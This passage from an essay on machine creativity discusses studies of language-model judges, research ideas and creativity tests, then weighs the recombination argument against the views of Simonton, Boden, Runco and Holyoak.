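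Ono Filho also found that a judge can mistake repetition for originality. The judge in this study read long texts in short sections. When the interruptions rotated through the same four sentences, the model often copied passages it had written earlier. The judge scored many of these copies as surprising and as making good connections, partly because the originals were too far back to be in the section it was reading. In the first version of the study, the judge also credited the model with sentences that Ono Filho had inserted.

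### Research ideas put into practice

Research ideas are harder to judge than stories because their value depends on results that nobody has yet. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write or review research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from a model, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'. The model produced only about 200 different ideas in 4,000 attempts, however. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers' preferences 53 per cent of the time, but the reviewers agreed with one another only 56 per cent of the time.

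In a follow-up study in 2025, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and then wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. This eliminated the model's earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. The models involved are now old, so the comparison may have changed. But the study also shows how little the first reviewers could tell from a written proposal, which supports Simonton's premise that people have to test their ideas.

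Models can learn to predict results if they have enough past results. The system described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* learned from about 6,000 pairs of research ideas with known outcomes. It then identified the better of two new ideas 77 per cent of the time, while standard models such as o3 did no better than guessing. On a smaller set of language-processing ideas, the system was right 64 per cent of the time and human experts 49 per cent. Xu and colleagues' selector also learned from results and kept most of the best programs, but both systems needed thousands of ideas to be tested first.

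### Whether creativity tests predict useful ideas

Choosing a model by its score on a creativity test would save a lot of work if such scores predicted useful ideas. Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on four word tests with their results on seven benchmarks. The test in which models list ten different nouns best predicted creative writing, with correlations of .49 to .76 on three benchmarks. After they removed the part of the writing scores that general ability explained, the correlations were still .39 to .68. Mednick's test of remote associations correlated with writing at .44 to .62, but once they allowed for general ability, the correlations fell to between .08 and .28, none of them statistically significant.

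No test significantly predicted the quality of scientific ideas after this adjustment. A sample of 20 to 22 models was only large enough to detect a correlation of about .56 or more, so a weaker relationship may exist. A panel of language models scored the ideas and nobody carried them out, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the ideas worked.

A program can also score high on the ten-noun test without having any ideas. A simple one that picks words by their numerical distance from one another scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models. Creativity tests are weak predictors of creative achievement in people too. Schapiro and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of only about .2 between scores for unusual uses of objects and self-reported creative achievement.

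### Which step limits current models

The usefulness of varied ideas depends on how well someone can choose among them. Suppose each idea has a 1 in 10 chance of being good, independently of the others, and a person can put only one into practice. The table shows the chance that the chosen idea is good.

| Different ideas | Choosing at random | Choosing perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
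| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 40 | 10% | 99% |

Having more ideas helps a great deal if the choice among them is reliable, but not if it is random. In mathematics and programming, a strict evaluator can often choose almost perfectly. The search then fails only if no candidate is good enough, so variation is the main limit. Ono Filho's result suggests that better candidates matter more here than additional ones.

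The sameness of language models' fiction, jokes and names is a serious limit for anyone who wants several options, and for a group of people who all ask the same model. Someone who wants one good story may never notice it. Primers seem to reduce the sameness considerably, but a reader with good taste still has to choose the best answer, because models used as judges disagree with people so often.

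Selection is the main limit in research planning and product design, where a proper test can take months. Models have predicted poorly which proposals will succeed unless they have learned from many earlier results, and experts reading the same proposals have done little better. A hundred more proposals from a model would therefore mostly add to a research group's work.

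## Whether recombination by a machine is real novelty

Some critics deny that a language model's ideas are new at all, however varied they are and however well someone chooses among them. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A generative model only recombines its training data.
2. Recombining existing material creates nothing new.
3. A model's output is therefore not new.

The argument goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might compose elaborate music, but she believed the ideas would come from the people who programmed it. Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, reports the same view among present-day sceptics.

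Programs that outdo their programmers make this view hard to defend. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) gives the example of the artist Harold Cohen, who considered himself a first-class colourist and AARON, the painting program he wrote, a world-class one. Sceptics now tend to credit the training data instead of the programmer. Nobody at Anthropic could have told Claude how to produce a 3-SAT algorithm that nobody knew, but Claude had learned from a great deal of human-written mathematics.

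Alan Turing's 1950 reply to Lovelace applies to both versions. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

### How large the pieces are

The first premise is familiar from the phrase "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues applied to language models. In the philosophy thesis *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, Moody (2025) takes Bender to mean that models can only copy and paste statistically likely pieces of text. Moody treats this as a testable claim and concludes from experiments that models are somewhat parrot-like but can still produce creative scientific work.

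Both premises depend on how large the pieces are. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so everything it writes recombines tokens from its training data. *Hamlet* likewise recombines the letters of the alphabet, yet it was a new work, so rearranging such small pieces can still produce something new.

With larger pieces, such as whole paragraphs, the second premise becomes more plausible, because a text assembled from other people's paragraphs contains little that is new. But the first premise is then false, since models regularly write paragraphs that appear nowhere in their training data. The argument works only if both premises are true for pieces of the same size.

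The best candidates are concepts and methods. Models borrow these heavily, as when OpenAI's solutions reused Roman Sauer's favourite trick. The first premise is not quite true even here, because in post-training a model can also learn from its own attempts which methods pass a test. But it is nearly true, so the argument depends on the second premise, which Simonton's theory contradicts.

### What Simonton's model implies

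*Scientific Creativity* presents creativity in the arts and sciences as combinatorial. The combination is new even if its elements are old. If recombination created nothing new, Newton's combination of Galileo's mechanics with Kepler's astronomy would not have been new.

Simonton was writing about people, and his 2022 article discusses genetic algorithms but not language models, so any conclusion about language models is an inference. But the inference is fairly safe, because the second premise is about recombination in general, and one human counterexample refutes it. A sceptic could restrict the premise to recombination by machines, but would then have to explain why a combination that is new when a person makes it is not new when a program makes it.

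Refuting the second premise doesn't prove that a given output is new, because a model might have copied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kronfeldner requires a creative idea to be original, meaning that its creator did not copy it, a condition that Newton and Leibniz both met with calculus. This is a better test for language models than asking whether they recombine, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. The test is easiest to pass on an open problem, where there was no solution to copy.

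Language models' answers also resemble one another much more than people's do. This is a reason to expect fewer new ideas from them, though they may still produce some.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden thinks that combination is only one of three ways to produce new ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, and Shakespeare described sleep as someone mending a torn sleeve.
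- Exploratory creativity works within the rules of an accepted style, which she calls a conceptual space. Dickens put seven adjectives in front of "sinner" to describe Scrooge, which is unusual, but English grammar allows it.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music has a home key, and Kekulé dropped the assumption that carbon atoms form only open chains.

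People find combination the easiest of the three, but Boden argued in 2009 that it was the hardest for computers. A program can join ideas at random endlessly, but it needs vast knowledge of the world to identify which combinations are interesting. One of the best programs of the time, JAPE, made up punning riddles from templates and a network of more than 30,000 words. It could describe a strange market as "a bizarre bazaar", but it would have needed knowledge of worry, knitting and sleeves to work out why Shakespeare's image is effective.

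Language models have since learned many of these associations, so it is no longer hard for a program to produce apt combinations, but judging them is still difficult. In an article for IAI, a philosophy publisher, Boden called relevance, or value, "the key problem". Language models' judgments of creative writing often differ from people's.

### Whether combination can change the rules

*Scientific Creativity* claims that even the discoveries Boden would call transformational are combinations, and gives Einstein's special theory of relativity as an example. The theory has parts, but listing them doesn't explain what changed. Similarly, describing benzene as carbon atoms combined with a ring leaves out the assumption that Kekulé had to give up.

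A defender could treat the rules as elements. If a style has five rules and an artist can keep or drop each one, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of rules. Changing the style means choosing one of the other 31. Boden mentions a similar proposal by Geraint Wiggins, that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. She replies that the two still differ, because exploration does not change the original rules. But she concedes that there is no sharp boundary between them, since even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before.

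An artist has to know the five rules to choose among the 32 sets. But Boden points out that the rules of a style are usually implicit, and people may notice one only when somebody breaks it. A new rule could also be almost anything, so there is no complete list to choose from. The combinatorial account therefore describes a transformation better after it has happened than before.

The two-step theory of blind variation and selective retention does not have this problem. A changed rule is a variation, and a creator who can't tell whether it will work has to test it. Simonton's formula does not require an idea to be a combination. He also defends the claim that ideas are combinations, but the two-step theory could be true even if some are not.

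### Programs that left their original space

Boden's main examples of machine transformation are evolutionary programs, which can change their own rules. Karl Sims's 1991 program displayed 12 images at a time, and a person chose one or two as parents of the next 12. Because the program could put one image-making procedure inside another, an image might look nothing like its parents. Boden thinks the program was almost too transformational, because it made such large changes that it could not keep to a style. The sculptor William Latham allowed his own program only small changes, and it produced images that he could not have imagined but that were still recognizably in his style.

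Researchers at the University of Sussex reported a better example in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm on real hardware to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in.

Some critics had argued that a program could improve an existing kind of sensor but never evolve a new one, because the programmer decides in advance what it can respond to. The Sussex circuit is a counterexample, but the program could not recognize that it had made a receiver. The researchers had to work that out afterwards.

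The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more recent candidate. Anyone who believed the hypothesis had no reason to look for a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, so the result changed what researchers considered possible. But without a record of Claude's attempts, it is hard to say whether Claude changed a rule or explored known methods further.

### Runco on authenticity and intention

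Moody separates the question of whether a product is creative from whether its producer is. In the thesis, a product is creative if it is new, valuable and surprising. A creative producer must also have "flair", which includes purpose, understanding and judgement. Most objections to how machines work are about the producer.

In a review of an article called "The Hard Problems of AI", the psychologist Mark Runco (2025) argues that if AI can satisfy the standard two-part definition of creativity, the definition is too generous. He would add authenticity, meaning honest self-expression, and intentionality, meaning deliberate choice. He also argues that people find their own problems out of interest, whereas AI produces hypotheses only when someone prompts it. He calls what AI produces artificial creativity, or perhaps pseudo-creativity.

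Runco imagines two students, one who hands in polished work written by a chatbot and one who hands in rougher work of their own. The second student was more creative and deserves more credit, but the chatbot's work could still contain a new idea. Runco makes a similar point about the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's question of whether submarines can swim. Runco says they can't, because a submarine makes no choices and nobody could teach a person to swim by describing how a submarine moves. That is a good reason for psychologists to study people, but Runco accepts that the submarine still moves through the water.

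"Pseudo-creativity" is the wrong word for a machine's best results. Runco uses it for things that may be original but are not effective, and a machine's correct proof is effective. Changing a definition because machines have met it also risks ruling out any result as evidence that they are creative.

His point about prompts is easier to check. When Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proved a different result that nobody had asked for. Claude did need a prompt to start, but people also often work on problems that others give them. According to the traditional story, a king asked Archimedes whether his crown was pure gold.

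Simonton also writes that BVSR requires "exceptional intentionality". This doesn't necessarily rule out machines, because the formula for creativity has no term for intention, and a program can run a million trials without needing motivation to continue.

### Holyoak's poem

Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist and poet, compares one of his own poems with one by GPT-5 in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025). Both poems started from a line in the television series *The Leopard*, where a dying prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness. Holyoak was 75, and his house had recently burned down. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins, and within minutes he decided to write a poem called "The Sifter".

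He spent three and a half months on his poem. He was stuck until he saw sea grass swaying under the water in Sweden, which eventually led him to alternate formal stanzas with short fragments of memory. One fragment describes how his newborn son looked at him. GPT-5 wrote 18 lines of conventional rhyming verse in less than a minute. Two poets who didn't know which poem was which both identified the machine's. One called it bland, and the other compared it to a closed system of platitudes.

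This is a single comparison, and GPT-5 had no chance to revise. Holyoak also cites a study in which non-expert readers preferred AI-generated poems for their simplicity. His description of how he worked is more informative than the poets' verdict, and some of it fits Simonton's theory well. He tried and discarded a series of words for the roles people play in life. He needed a rhyme, found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and from it got the image of last year's first snowflake, although it never snows where he lives. Searching a list gave him an image that his own experience had not, but the sea grass and his son's gaze came from his life.

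Holyoak's main argument is about autonomy and experience. He chose his own goal, judged the results himself and had feelings to express, whereas he thinks an AI has no emotions and no self. In 1949 the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson similarly required a machine to write a sonnet because of what it felt, and to "know that it had written it". In his article, Holyoak assumes without argument that models have no experience.

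Holyoak compares art to a footprint. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but only a foot can make a real footprint, and any lookalike is a fake. If art has to come from an authentic human process, AI art will always be fake. But a fake footprint can still have a shape that nobody has seen before, so the comparison is about authenticity, not novelty. Holyoak accepts that a suitably trained model might have written his poem. He also says that we would welcome a cure for cancer whether a person or a machine found it.

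### Penicillin and the creative process

Runco and Holyoak both distinguish human creativity by the process behind it. Simonton doubts that a special creative process exists, and wrote in 2022 that "There's no such thing."

Simonton gives the example of Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in *Creativity, Genius, and Creative Genius*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming handbook. Adam Green and colleagues define creativity as a process in which people direct their attention inwards with the goal of generating something. Fleming was on holiday with his family when a mould contaminated one of his bacterial cultures, and he returned to find it killing the bacteria. Nobody had been trying to generate the discovery, so it would not fit that definition, but it would still count as creative under one based on social recognition.

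*Scientific Creativity* applies the formula to the same case. It sets p at 0 because Fleming would never have thought of contaminating a culture on purpose, and v at 0 because nobody knew that moulds could kill bacteria. With u close to 1, creativity is close to its maximum.

If people don't need a special process to be creative, a machine that lacks one could be creative too. Simonton does not draw this conclusion about language models in either work, and the example supports it only in part. The mould arrived by accident, which shows that an idea can begin without intention, but someone still has to recognize its value. Fleming noticed what the mould was doing, while most bacteriologists of his time, according to *Scientific Creativity*, would have sterilized the dish without a second thought. Runco could therefore reply that the authentic part of the discovery was Fleming's decision to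 look more closely.

### Whether a model has knowledge and surprise

*Scientific Creativity* defines p, u and v by the scientist's "subjective experience". If Simonton means conscious experience, the formula doesn't apply to anything that lacks it. An unconscious model's ideas would then have no creativity score, rather than a score of 0.

Simonton's other remarks don't require a researcher to know what an experience is like. He counts unconscious knowledge as knowledge, as in the case of the gambler who always calls heads, and he suggests estimating p from how early an idea comes up. By this standard, a model's forecasts could be direct evidence of v, and the frequency of its ideas could be direct evidence of p.

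A sceptic who says that language models know nothing would have to give their useful and improbable ideas the highest creativity scores, because v would be 0. Suppose a program picks six random digits and happens to open a safe. Its p is one in a million, u is 1 and, since the program knows nothing, v is 0. Its creativity score is almost exactly 1, although nobody would call the program creative.

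The best way to avoid this is to require that the system can learn. Surprise is meant to reflect learning, and the random program learns nothing from opening the safe, so the result can't count as surprising, even though the program started with no knowledge. Tsao and colleagues' formula multiplies utility by learning, so the program scores 0.

Language models partly meet this requirement. When AutoDiscovery showed its model the result of an experiment, the model's forecasts changed, which is surprise in one sense. Simonton's formula requires only this change in knowledge, but Jefferson and Holyoak would also require the feeling of surprise, which the model may not have. What the model learned also disappears at the end of the session unless someone stores it.

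It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. About 60 copies of Claude worked together on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If one copy had tested an idea and another had not, v would be close to 1 for the first and might be close to 0 for the second. Research groups have the same problem, and *Scientific Creativity* deliberately leaves out what happens in lab meetings.

### Who does the selecting

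People set most of the standards that machines use to select ideas. Graders reward some answers in post-training, programmers write the evaluators for search programs, and users choose the results they like. Critics can object that a model has only its graders' preferences and no judgement of its own about which ideas are worth showing.

But people also get many of their standards from others. Watson did not invent the criteria his model of DNA had to satisfy, which came from several scientific specialities. If borrowed standards ruled out creativity, few scientists would be creative.

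A better test may be whether a creator can revise the standards it uses to judge its work. Holyoak set out to write a poem about resignation, found that it ended more hopefully, and accepted the change. Sims's program could not do this, because Sims did not know which visual qualities to reward and so gave it no way to judge images. A language model can decide that a different goal is more promising, as Claude did when it turned from the Riemann hypothesis to a more limited result. It is hard to say how much of such a decision comes from training, but people's decisions also depend on upbringing and education.

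The amount of human selection varies widely. Someone who picks one of 12 images in each of 20 rounds of Sims's program follows one of 12²⁰ possible paths, or about 4 × 10²¹, so their taste can greatly influence the final image. Someone who asks a model for ten poems and keeps the best makes only one choice among ten. Someone who runs a proof through Lean has no influence on the verdict, although people chose the problem and wrote Lean's rules.

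### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot invents a claim that a drug helps with a disease. Doctors assume the claim is false, but one of them tests it and finds the drug works. In a second case, a program produces 1,000 images and a person keeps one. In a third, a model proves an open conjecture and a computer checks the proof. The table shows what each position likely implies about each case.

| Position | Invented claim that proves right | Rare image that a person chooses | Proof found and checked by machine |
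|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination argument | Not new | Not new | Not new |
| Simonton's formula | Lucky guess or creative idea | Creative for the person who chooses | Creative if the model couldn't foresee it |
| Boden's three kinds | Combinational | Exploratory or transformational | Usually exploratory |
| Runco's added criteria | Artificial creativity | Only the person's choice is authentic | Artificial creativity |
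| Holyoak's view | Valuable whatever its origin | Not authentic art | Valuable whatever its origin |

The invented claim is a lucky guess if the chatbot makes it in most of its answers. If it makes the claim in only one of 100 answers, p is .01 and, with u at .9, creativity depends on v. The chatbot may have stated the claim with complete confidence, but v measures knowledge, so it should be close to 0, which makes creativity about .89. If v meant expectation, as it did in Simonton's 2012 article, it might be .95, and creativity would be only .04. Either way, the chatbot supplied the variation and the doctor did the selecting. Unless someone tells the chatbot the result, it learns nothing and, like the program that opened the safe, is not surprised.

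The formula is hard to apply to the image, because the program supplies its probability and the person supplies its utility. For the person alone, p and v are close to 0, since the person would never have thought of the image and couldn't have known they would like it. If u is .9, their creativity is about .9. But someone who finds the perfect wallpaper in a catalogue could get the same score. This is the same weakness as in the case of the school-leaver who chose a degree from a list. The formula measures how original, useful and surprising an idea is to someone, but doesn't account for who produced it.

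The recombination argument is weakest when applied to the proof. A formal proof combines axioms and earlier results by rules that mathematicians already accept. If recombination created nothing new, nobody would have proved a new theorem. The proof's personal creativity could still be modest. If the model found the key idea in 40 out of 100 attempts, p would be .4 and creativity could not exceed .6, even if no mathematician had thought of the idea in a century.
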